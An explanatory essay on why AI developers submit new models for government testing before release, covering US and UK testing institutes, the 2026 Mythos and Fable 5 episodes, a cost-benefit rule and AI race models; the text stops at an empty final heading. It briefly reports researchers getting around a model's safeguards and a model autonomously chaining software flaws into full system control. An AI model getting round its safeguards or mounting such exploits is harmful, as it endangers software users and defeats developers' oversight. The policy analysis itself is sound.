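# Why AI Developers Submit New Models to Governments Before Release, or Do Not

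## What is pre-clearance of an AI model?

Pre-clearance of an AI model means that a developer submits a new model to a government and does not release it until the government agrees, whether or not a law requires the developer to wait. In pre-deployment testing, an outside body examines a model before release but has no power to stop the release. No US federal law requires either. Testing becomes pre-clearance in practice if a company submits a model and then delays its release until officials seem satisfied, even if the company never agreed to pre-clearance.

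Only a few companies face the choice of whether to submit new models to governments before release. In the United States they include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Microsoft, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. They compete to build frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* uses a stricter definition, "the most advanced general purpose model at any moment". Under either definition, the models that qualify change as AI advances. In July 2023 the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limited a set of safety pledges to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The pledges therefore did not cover a new model that only matched the most powerful one.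 President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 instead defines a "covered frontier model" as one whose hacking ability crosses a classified threshold.

### From the end of training to general release

After training a model, and before anyone outside the company uses it, the developer's own staff measure what it can do and try to provoke it into doing harm, a practice known as red-teaming. They look for dangers such as those in the White House pledges of 2023, including help with biological or chemical weapons, skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the ability to control physical systems or copy itself. They also add safeguards by training the model to refuse dangerous requests and building filters that block dangerous answers.

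Outside testers, including specialist firms, academics and government institutes, examine the model next. Some developers then give a small group of chosen customers a preview before general release, when any customer can use the model. The stages overlap, and a developer in a hurry can shorten or skip some of them. After the general release of an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, and the developer can't take them back.

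A government can get involved at almost any point in this sequence. It can ask about a model still in development, test a finished one alongside other outsiders, or help choose who gets the limited preview. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes the steps that the Trump administration settled on in June 2026. The government gets access first, for up to 30 days. A limited preview follows for "trusted partners", organisations that the developer and the government pick together, and then the model is released more widely.

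A government can also test a model after its public release. The US testing centre has done this with Chinese open-weight models. NIST, the federal standards institute that houses the centre, lists evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, 2026. Such a test can warn American users about a model, but it comes too late to change what the developer released.

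### How much say a government can have

At one extreme, the developer has no contact with the government. It tests the model alone, chooses the release date and shares no confidential information with officials, who learn about the model when the public does.

Notice gives officials time to prepare before a model's release. The developer tells them that the model exists and what it can do, and may share its own test results, but doesn't let them use the model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 worked this way. It required developers to submit the results of their internal safety tests but did not have the government run its own, according to a correction to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Notice can thus be compulsory and still let the company decide when to release the model. Companies can also give notice voluntarily, as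 Anthropic did when it briefed the Trump administration on its Mythos model in 2026. Its co-founder Jack Clark explained in Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) that "the government has to know about this stuff".

Under voluntary testing, government evaluators can examine the model itself instead of relying on the company's account of it, and they can suggest fixes. The developer gives up some secrecy but still decides what to change and when to release the model, and it can stop cooperating. In the spring of 2026, some White House officials wanted to strengthen the government's position by giving it first access to new models, without letting it block their release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), which cited the *New York Times*.

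Pre-clearance starts when an official asks a company to delay a model or release it to fewer people, and the company complies. The law has not changed, and the developer may still legally refuse. But the government may buy the company's products and control its exports, so a company that refuses risks harming its business. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) cites a report in The Information that the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of a new model on national security grounds. When a company complies with such a request, the government controls the release date without having to write down a standard, meet a deadline or give reasons.

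Under licensing, the law bars a developer from releasing a model without government approval. How much control the developer keeps depends on how legislators write the rule, especially on whether it includes published criteria, a time limit for the regulator and a right of appeal. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested something close to licensing on May 6, 2026. Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quotes him describing a process in which models would reach the public "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", a reference to the agency that approves medicines in the United States. The administration backed away from that within a month. Its June order, published in the Federal Register, rules out using the order to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting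 requirement".

### The two testing institutes

The American tester is CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office within NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute after the 2023 executive order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025. The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described the change as "pro-innovation, pro-science." In 2026 the office became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, a name that uses President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence."

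NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* has roles that could conflict, because it is supposed to both test developers' models and support the developers. Its tasks, as listed on its NIST page, include leading unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers under voluntary agreements with developers. They also include serving as the industry's main point of contact in government and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

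CAISI lacks authority. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* credits it with some of the best technical staff in Washington but points out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to them. Its leadership has been unsteady too. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lasted four days as director in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and as of November the head of NIST was filling in. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites two former government officials who said that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted in the story fear political interference, while others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money.

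The centre would benefit from more funding. The Associated Press puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer estimates about $15 million for 2026, including half of a $10 million loan spread over two years, and says the British institute has almost six times as much. Both estimates imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

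That counterpart is the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. It can't block a release either, but it has more than three times CAISI's staff and close ties to Britain's cybersecurity agency. It also started testing models early. MeriTalk reported that Anthropic gave it Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test before launching the model in June 2024.

### From promises to test agreements, 2023 to 2024

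American pre-deployment testing began with voluntary commitments that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made on July 21, 2023, and that the White House announced in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies pledged to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and to share information about risks with one another and with governments. They did not promise to let any government test a model or to wait for its opinion. The administration called the commitments a first step towards binding rules, and the companies meant to keep to them until such rules were in place.

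A year later, on August 29, 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with what was then the US AI Safety Institute. Under the terms described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get direct access to major new models before and after their public release, do joint research with the companies on measuring and reducing risks, and suggest safety improvements in collaboration with the British institute. The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), but they turned a general pledge to use outside testers into a standing arrangement with a specific government office.

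That arrangement continued after January 20, 2025, when President Trump revoked the Biden order behind it. Within weeks, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by worrying about safety. The institute lost the word "safety" from its name but kept testing models. As late as March 20, 2026, the White House published a legislative framework that, as GZERO Media summarised it, aimed to give American AI companies largely free rein to keep them ahead of China.

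### Mythos Preview and the agreements of May 2026

Eighteen days after that framework appeared, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it did not intend to put on general sale. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company's researchers had used the model for a few weeks to look for security holes and had found thousands of serious ones unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model did nearly all of the work without human steering. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for unusual security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. In the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model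 combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine.

These are the developer's own claims about its product, and few outsiders could check them. At the time, even CISA, the main US civilian cybersecurity agency, had no access to Mythos, according to GZERO Media. But the software's maintainers had patched the three flaws by the day of the announcement, which suggests the flaws were real.

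Anthropic released Mythos as a limited preview to launch partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It wanted defenders to be able to repair their systems before other developers' models became as capable. In June, after several weeks of work with those partners and the US government, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

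The money at stake was part of what alarmed Washington. On the day of the April announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met with the heads of large banks in Washington to make sure they were preparing for attacks. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) revealed the meeting three days later. Financial institutions had warned that advanced models could expose the Federal Reserve's payment systems. One of these systems, Fedwire, carried more than $283 trillion in transfers in the first quarter of 2026, according to Mueller. Bessent later steered the administration away from its hands-off approach.

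The other worry was that nothing had obliged Anthropic to hold Mythos back. Banks and hospitals had a few months' grace because Anthropic chose to give it to them, and the next developer with such a model might choose differently. Axios reported in early May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already matched Mythos and that Chinese developers were racing to catch up. A source told Axios that officials had begun work on safety tests for AI used by government bodies before Mythos came out, so the model was not the sole cause of the shift. But it made the subject urgent for people at the Treasury and the White House who had previously had little reason to care about AI testing.

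On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its 2024 partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under updated memoranda, a spokesperson said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Five leading American developers now had testing arrangements with the centre. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the new agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after release and do related research. The tests may take place in classified settings, and staff from other parts of government may join in through the TRAINS Taskforce, whose founding members included the Defense Department and the National Security Agency.

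Developers also frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. This lets testers measure abilities that are hard to measure when a model refuses to help, such as how good a cyberattack it could mount. Those abilities matter because safeguards can fail. The developer therefore hands over a more dangerous version of the model than any ordinary customer will get.

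By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models, so government testing was already routine before the political mood changed. The figure is less informative about pre-clearance because it includes tests done after release as well as before, and NIST did not break it down by developer or disclose whether any test had delayed a launch. The agreements' stated aims are to share information, encourage voluntary product improvements and keep the government informed about what AI can do. NIST's announcement mentions no power to hold a model back.

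Within a week, the Commerce Department removed its announcement of the agreements from its website. The link first led to an error page and later to CAISI's site, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The department gave no explanation, and CAISI continued testing.

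## What does a developer gain and lose by submitting a model first?

A developer that has finished a model and has no rivals to worry about can release it now, or let the government examine it first and wait for an answer. If it waits, it loses sales, some secrecy and some control over the launch. It mainly gains a better chance that officials will not interfere with the model once customers depend on it.

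### The costs

Delay is the easiest cost to count. If a review delays the release by *d* days, and the developer would have made an extra *V* on each of those days, the delay costs *dV*. The wait may be longer than the window of up to 30 days in the White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, points out that ordinary customers usually get a model only after the trusted partners do.

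A May draft of the executive order gave the government up to 90 days with a model before release, while some industry officials pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). This suggests that those officials would accept a two-week wait but not a three-month one.

Outsiders can only guess at *V*. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $183 million a day. Most of that money would have come in without a new model, because customers keep paying for the old ones. *V* covers only the extra profit from the new model, through new customers, heavier use or higher prices. It also changes quickly. In May, Anthropic put its revenue at a yearly rate of more than $47 billion, or about $129 million a day, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases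 Claude Fable 5*. The developer can't make up the lost days at the end of the model's life, because its next model will probably replace this one at about the same date regardless.

A review can also end in conditions the developer didn't expect. OpenAI showed its GPT-5.6 model to the government for a month before the launch in June 2026, and it knew it might have to stagger the release. But it did not expect officials to approve customers one by one or to limit the launch to about 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

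Other conditions make the product worse. Anthropic had to fix its Fable 5 model before the government would let it back on the market that summer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the fix, a new classifier (a small AI system that screens requests and answers). More than 99% of the time, the classifier blocks the hacking-related technique that had worried officials, but it also stops more of the harmless requests made during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic made this change after launch, but officials could ask for the same change during a review before release. If the chance of conditions is *q* and the developer would lose *C* from them, the expected loss is *qC*.

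A developer that submits a model first also has to reveal confidential material. Anthropic has given government researchers non-public configurations of its systems, internal security information, early safeguards and data from its classifiers, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. If such material leaked, it could help a competitor copy the product or an attacker get around its defences. The executive order calls for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual-property protections, including protection against insiders. Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order*, still advise developers to insist on legal and technical assurances against leaks through public disclosure requests and foreign espionage before handing anything over.

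*K* also includes people and machines. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised to assign technical staff to work with government evaluators and to provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. The company could have used those engineers and chips on its own products.

Judging by its public statements, OpenAI worried most about setting a precedent. It launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the government's request, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

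A developer that lets officials vet its customers once may reasonably worry about having to do so for every later model. Hayes and colleagues warn that voluntary terms tend to end up in procurement standards and contracts, and Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* says that taking part may become an industry norm. *C* should therefore include the cost of meeting the same condition again.

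### The benefits

The largest potential benefit is a lower risk of a shutdown after launch. In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, and the company had to switch both off for everyone. The government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

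The loss from a shutdown, *L*, is larger than the sales missed while the model is off. Anthropic's prospectus warned of "significant reputational harm" among customers, partners, employees and investors whatever the final outcome, and said that similar government actions could happen again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). After the ban, the forecasting company FutureSearch lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would go public by May 21, 2027, from about 88% to about 78%. It reasoned that Anthropic would have to tell investors that the government could switch off its top product on short notice. Anthropic went public in November, but when it had to decide how to respond to the ban, a ten-point drop in the chance of so large a share sale was a serious loss.

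It is harder to show that submitting a model reduces the risk. OpenAI had been working with the administration on GPT-5.6 since before the Fable 5 order and got a restricted launch instead of a ban, which is consistent with early contact helping. But this is one case, and by then officials had seen how a sudden ban affected customers. Anthropic had done nearly two years of testing work with the government and still lost Fable 5.

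Submitting a model does little for a company that officials distrust for other reasons, including political ones. Anthropic told investors that its views on AI safety might bring "political backlash" or "disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

Submitting a model could even raise the risk of a shutdown, by showing officials a danger they would otherwise have missed. But the Fable 5 case is weak support for not submitting, because the government learned of the problem from a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around the model's safeguards. Developers can't control who tests a model after its release or whom those testers tell.

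Fixing a model before launch is also less disruptive than fixing it afterward. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic before it restored access. Because this work came after launch, customers lost access to a tool they had already started to use, whereas the same two weeks of work before launch would have been an ordinary delay.

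Government testers also know things that a private company can't easily learn. The clearest case is nuclear weapons, where much of the relevant knowledge is secret. Anthropic developed a classifier for nuclear misuse with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that looks after the American nuclear arsenal, and runs it on real conversations with Claude. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says governments have deep expertise in areas such as cybersecurity. AISI's specialists in attacking AI systems work with developers to find weaknesses and strengthen safeguards.

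But a developer can get much of this help without agreeing to wait. The nuclear classifier came out of a separate partnership, and Anthropic's work with the two institutes was voluntary testing, with no official sign-off. The benefit of holding a release is mostly limited to findings that arrive late but still in time to change the safeguards before launch.

Government contracts give some companies another reason to take part. TechTarget expects that participation may become an unofficial requirement for businesses with federal contracts. In June the Department of War announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). The cause was a dispute over military use of Claude, so the episode shows how quickly a developer can lose government business after falling out with the government. It doesn't show whether submitting models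 early prevents such disputes.

A good result can also reassure customers and investors. When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic could tell them that CAISI's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". According to Mondaq, the reputational damage from refusing testing, together with the risk of national security scrutiny, may make participation nearly compulsory in practice.

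The weakest benefit is protection if a model later causes harm. Cooper and colleagues write that developers who decline testing could face criticism if a released model damages national security. A developer that took part can at least reply that officials saw the model first. This defence is only political, because the order offers no legal immunity in return for a review and creates no right that a company could enforce against the government.

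### The decision rule

These pieces fit into a simple rule. A developer that cares only about expected profit should submit its model if

*dV* + *qC* + *K* < (*p₀* − *p₁*)*L* + *B*

The left side adds up what the developer loses through delay, conditions and disclosure. On the right, *p₀* is the chance that the government later shuts the model down if the developer does not submit it, and *p₁* is the chance if it does. Multiplying the difference between them by the loss from a shutdown gives the average loss that submission prevents. *B* is the value of the other benefits, which are expertise, contracts, reputation and political cover.

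Suppose, using invented numbers, that each day of sales is worth $10 million and the review takes 14 days, so the delay costs $140 million. A one-in-five chance of conditions that would cost $100 million adds an expected $20 million. Disclosure costs another $20 million, bringing the total expected cost to $180 million.

The developer thinks the chance of a later shutdown is 40% if it doesn't submit and 5% if it does. A shutdown would cost it 480, so lowering the risk by 35 percentage points is worth 168. Other benefits add 30, for a total benefit of 198. This is slightly more than the cost of submitting, so the developer submits. It would break even at a delay of 15.8 days.

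A 30-day review would raise the costs to 340, far more than the benefits. Submitting would then be worthwhile only if the developer put the chance of a shutdown without submission at about 70% or more. With these numbers, lengthening the review from 14 days to 30 is enough to make a willing developer refuse, which is why the industry fought over the length of the window.

The decision also depends heavily on how long the damage from a shutdown lasts. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 18 days. At 10 a day, lost sales over that period would come to only 180. The other 300 in the example stands for lost trust, departing customers and nervous investors. If *L* were only 180, the benefits of submission would drop to 93 and the developer would release the model without review. A company that expects its customers to return immediately therefore expects to lose much less from a shutdown and has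 less reason to submit.

Precedent can also lead a developer not to submit. If officials would impose the same conditions on its next few models, the cost of conditions, *C*, could easily rise from 100 to 190, the point at which the developer in the 14-day case stops submitting.

### Testing during the developer's own preparation

The rule counts only the days that review adds to the schedule. Developers already spend weeks testing and adding safeguards before a launch, and a government team can review the model during the same weeks. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's cyber safeguards in the month before its release, and OpenAI spent several weeks attacking and hardening GPT-5.6. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to the company's newest model so staff could improve its safeguards (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic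 announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). A 30-day review could fit inside those six weeks.

If 20 days of the 30-day review in the example overlap with work the developer would have done anyway, the review adds only 10 days, and submitting makes sense again.

| Illustrative case | Days added | Costs ($ million) | Benefits ($ million) | Submit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
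| 14-day review, no overlap | 14 | 180 | 198 | Yes |
| 30-day review, no overlap | 30 | 340 | 198 | No |
| 30-day review, 20 days of overlap | 10 | 140 | 198 | Yes |

A long review that starts early can delay release less than a short one that starts when the product is ready to ship. A little more than 14 days of overlap with the developer's remaining work would be enough.

CAISI and AISI have already had access to Anthropic's systems at various stages of development, and the June order lets a developer ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that companies want that answer early so they can plan. They can't easily work it out themselves because the threshold is classified. Skadden advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow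 for up to 30 days of government access.

However, government testing is unlikely to overlap completely with the developer's own preparations for release. Testers can measure a model's raw abilities before its safeguards are ready, since developers often give them versions with the safeguards turned off, but they can't judge the final safeguards until those exist. If engineers rebuild a classifier in the last week, officials may reasonably want to test it again, which would delay the launch.

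Starting early doesn't remove the risk of conditions either. It reduces *dV* but may not reduce *qC* at all. OpenAI gave officials a month with GPT-5.6 and still had to accept a restricted launch it hadn't expected.

### The limits of the rule

The rule depends on inputs that nobody knows, and a small change in one can reverse its answer. In the 14-day example, the developer submits if it estimates a 40% chance of a shutdown without submission, but not if it estimates 36%. No company could tell those two apart, because there are too few past shutdowns to work out a rate and political moods change. Developers also have little published guidance. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies agreed in August to a review framework that the administration does not plan to publish.

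The inputs also depend on one another. Submission lowers the chance of a shutdown partly because officials can demand changes before launch, so a developer can't assume both that reviewers will ask for nothing and that their review will protect it. If *q* is close to zero because the testers barely look at the model, *p₁* may be only slightly lower than *p₀*.

Comparing average costs leaves out a developer's fear of a large, sudden loss. The cost of delay is nearly certain, so a developer can budget for it. A shutdown is unlikely but could come in the week before a share sale. A company preparing to go public might reasonably accept delays that cost more than its expected loss from a shutdown, much as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than their expected loss from fire.

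Some people in these companies also act on conviction. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's approach had led it "to accept costly delays", both to commercial releases and to its own staff's use of new models. The company chose the six-week delay itself, and at 10 a day it would cost 420, more than twice the total benefit of submission in the example. Self-interest may explain part of the decision, since a hacking scandal after launch would also be expensive. One could add conviction to *B* as another benefit, but then a large enough *B* would justify any choice, and the rule would no longer predict anything.

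A decision to submit also doesn't show how safe the developer thinks its model is. With the same *C*, *K*, *L* and *B* as in the example, a confident developer might expect a five-day review, a 5% chance of conditions, and only a 15% chance of a shutdown without review, compared with 2% after review. Its costs would be 75 and its benefits about 92, so it would submit.

A frightened developer expects the full 14 days and an 80% chance of conditions, which brings its costs to 240. But it thinks officials would probably shut the model down if it launched without asking. If review cuts the chance of a shutdown from 70% to 10%, the benefits are 318, more than the costs, so this developer submits too.

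A developer with moderate doubts about its model may choose not to submit it. Suppose it expects a 14-day review with a 40% chance of conditions, and expects review to cut the chance of a shutdown from 35% to 5%. If it would lose 200 by submitting and gain 174, it releases the model without review. A voluntary system could therefore attract the safest models and the most alarming ones but miss some in between, where an outside check might have found problems that the developer had persuaded itself not to worry about.

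## How does competition between labs change the choice?

Competition raises the cost of waiting. If a competitor launches an equally good model during the review, some customers will go to the competitor and stay there, so the developer loses more than the few days of extra profit included in the decision rule. The competitor faces the same risk, so each lab has to consider what the other will do.

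### The two-lab game

Suppose two labs finish similar models in the same week. Each can submit its model to the government and wait, or release it at once. The invented numbers below show how much each outcome is worth to the labs, with Lab A's value first.

| | Lab B submits | Lab B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A submits** | 10, 10 | 4, 12 |
| **Lab A releases** | 12, 4 | 6, 6 |

If both labs submit, neither takes customers from the other during the wait, and both launch models that officials have already seen. If only one submits, the other wins customers during the wait and gets 12, while the lab that submitted gets 4. If both release without submitting, they share the market as before, but each gets only 6 because each runs a higher risk of a shutdown or a hacking scandal.

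Lab A does better by releasing, whatever Lab B does. If B submits, A gets 12 by releasing and 10 by submitting. If B releases, A gets 6 by releasing and 4 by submitting. B faces the same payoffs, so both labs release and get 6 each, although each would get 10 if both submitted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

An expected penalty of more than 2 for releasing without review makes submitting the better choice. With an expected penalty of 3, releasing is worth 9 if the rival waits and 3 if the rival releases, which is less than submitting is worth in each case. If the government punished only one unreviewed release in ten, each penalty would have to exceed 20, which is more than a lab could gain from the launch.

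If the threat of a penalty works, neither lab is penalized, and each is 4 better off than without the rule. A lab can therefore sincerely ask for compulsory review even if it would not wait for review alone, because the rule also holds back its rival. But the rule has to apply to the rival too. If only Lab A expects a penalty, A submits, B releases, and A gets 4, the worst result in the table. A US rule would be hard to apply to foreign developers and open-weight models.

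Labs might also wait without any penalty if the payoffs were slightly different. Suppose customers distrust unreviewed models, so that releasing alone is worth 9 instead of 12. Each lab then does best by copying the other, so a believable promise to submit is enough to get both to submit.

Labs may also keep submitting because they will compete again at the next launch. Suppose each lab submits for as long as the other does, but stops for good once the other releases without review. A lab that skips review first gains 2 once and loses 4 at every later launch. It does better to keep submitting if each launch matters to it more than a third as much as the one before. However, this works only if each lab can see whether the other submitted, and NIST has not broken down CAISI's tests by developer.

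### Racing to the Precipice

The best-known model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) and allows any number of teams. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

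A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high *μ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

When none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n*, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so each team chooses that level of safety, or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety.

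Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capabilities, and when they know everyone's. With *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

When teams know more about their capabilities, the race becomes more dangerous because they can tell when cutting corners would help them win. A team that learns it is weak takes more risks to keep up. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and the larger its lead over the runner-up, the more careful it can be.

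Adding teams to a race can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take chances, and a weak team is less likely to win a race with more teams.

Applied to government review, the model predicts that a lab will submit if its lead is several months but not if it is a week. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview fits this prediction, since the company expected other developers to catch up later.

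But the model describes a single race with one winner, while real labs launch several AI models a year and can win back customers. It includes no government that could shut an AI model down. It also assumes that every precaution slows a lab down, though a review that overlaps with the lab's own testing may add few days or none.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

Newer work allows the labs to react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. When the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

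When the risk is low, the firms race, and joint restraint is not stable. Restraint becomes stable when the risk is high, and all-out racing does not last. In between, either can happen, much as in the version of the two-lab game where releasing alone is worth 9. Firms that care only about profit can thus restrain each other if they fear the same disaster. But many of the harms that worry a lab before a launch are not shared by its rivals. When the government shut down Fable 5, for example, Anthropic's rivals kept selling their models.

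Fudenberg and Koh also found that secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can hide new capabilities for a time, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so cheating becomes more attractive. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that knowledge adds danger, but the teams in their model choose a safety level only once and can't punish a rival that cuts corners. Labs that compete over many launches can punish such a rival, which makes openness more useful to them than it is in the older model.

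*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much one lab can achieve by slowing down alone. Gan models three labs that divide their computing power between customers, safety research and research to make AI more capable. They race from the point when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab bears only part of the danger that its speed adds but gets the full benefit of arriving early, including better odds of winning a commercial prize.

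In Gan's main case, racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that slows every lab extends this to 69 months and cuts the chance to 6%. If only one lab slows to that pace, the others cut the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, so the lone lab achieves only 27% of the reduction the common rule would bring.

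Safety work also does less without a limit on speed. When Gan made every lab raise its safety spending from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the labs also put more into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe fell only to 53.6%. The same spending under a common rule lowered it to 4.1%. This suggests that a safety test would not make labs less eager to hurry if it left the timing to them.

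These figures illustrate the argument and shouldn't be read as forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% instead, the common rule cuts it to 3.8%, a much smaller gain. The model also leaves out income from customers during the race, which a lab loses first when a review delays a launch.

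The race can even push companies into launches that they expect to lose money on. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions that cause this, in which nearly all of the reward goes to the winner and everyone shares the risk of catastrophe. Holding back wouldn't make a company safe, because its rival may launch anyway. The paper's model fits a race to a single decisive invention better than a market in which several companies sell similar chatbots.

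A lab may have a reason of its own to stagger a release. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models one lab whose new AI system can help both defenders and attackers. A defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and wait for users to install it, whereas an attacker needs only a working exploit. Releasing the system to both sides on the same day therefore doesn't help the defender and can leave it worse off. Giving defenders access first helps them, and it was also the lab's best choice in the paper's calibration.

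This supports limited previews like the one for Mythos, but the result depends on what the lab values. Landolt and colleagues count the defenders' welfare as part of the lab's own payoff, and a lab that cared only about sales would put less weight on it. Their model also includes only one lab. If a rival releases an equally capable model halfway through the preview, attackers get the capability anyway, and the first lab has delayed its launch for little benefit.

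A common rule can also fail if it is weak or covers the wrong companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. A low safety standard that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe, because the developer leaves more of the safety work to the specialist.

Experiments with people give some evidence that a lab in trouble takes more risks. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two companies race for an average of nine rounds, choosing between safe and unsafe development in each. The unsafe choice always earns more in that round but raises the company's chance of losing everything at the end.

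*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who were behind tended to choose unsafe development. This finding came from an exploratory analysis that the researchers hadn't registered in advance. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a lab's board has much more to lose and more time to think.

### Evidence of pressure to ship

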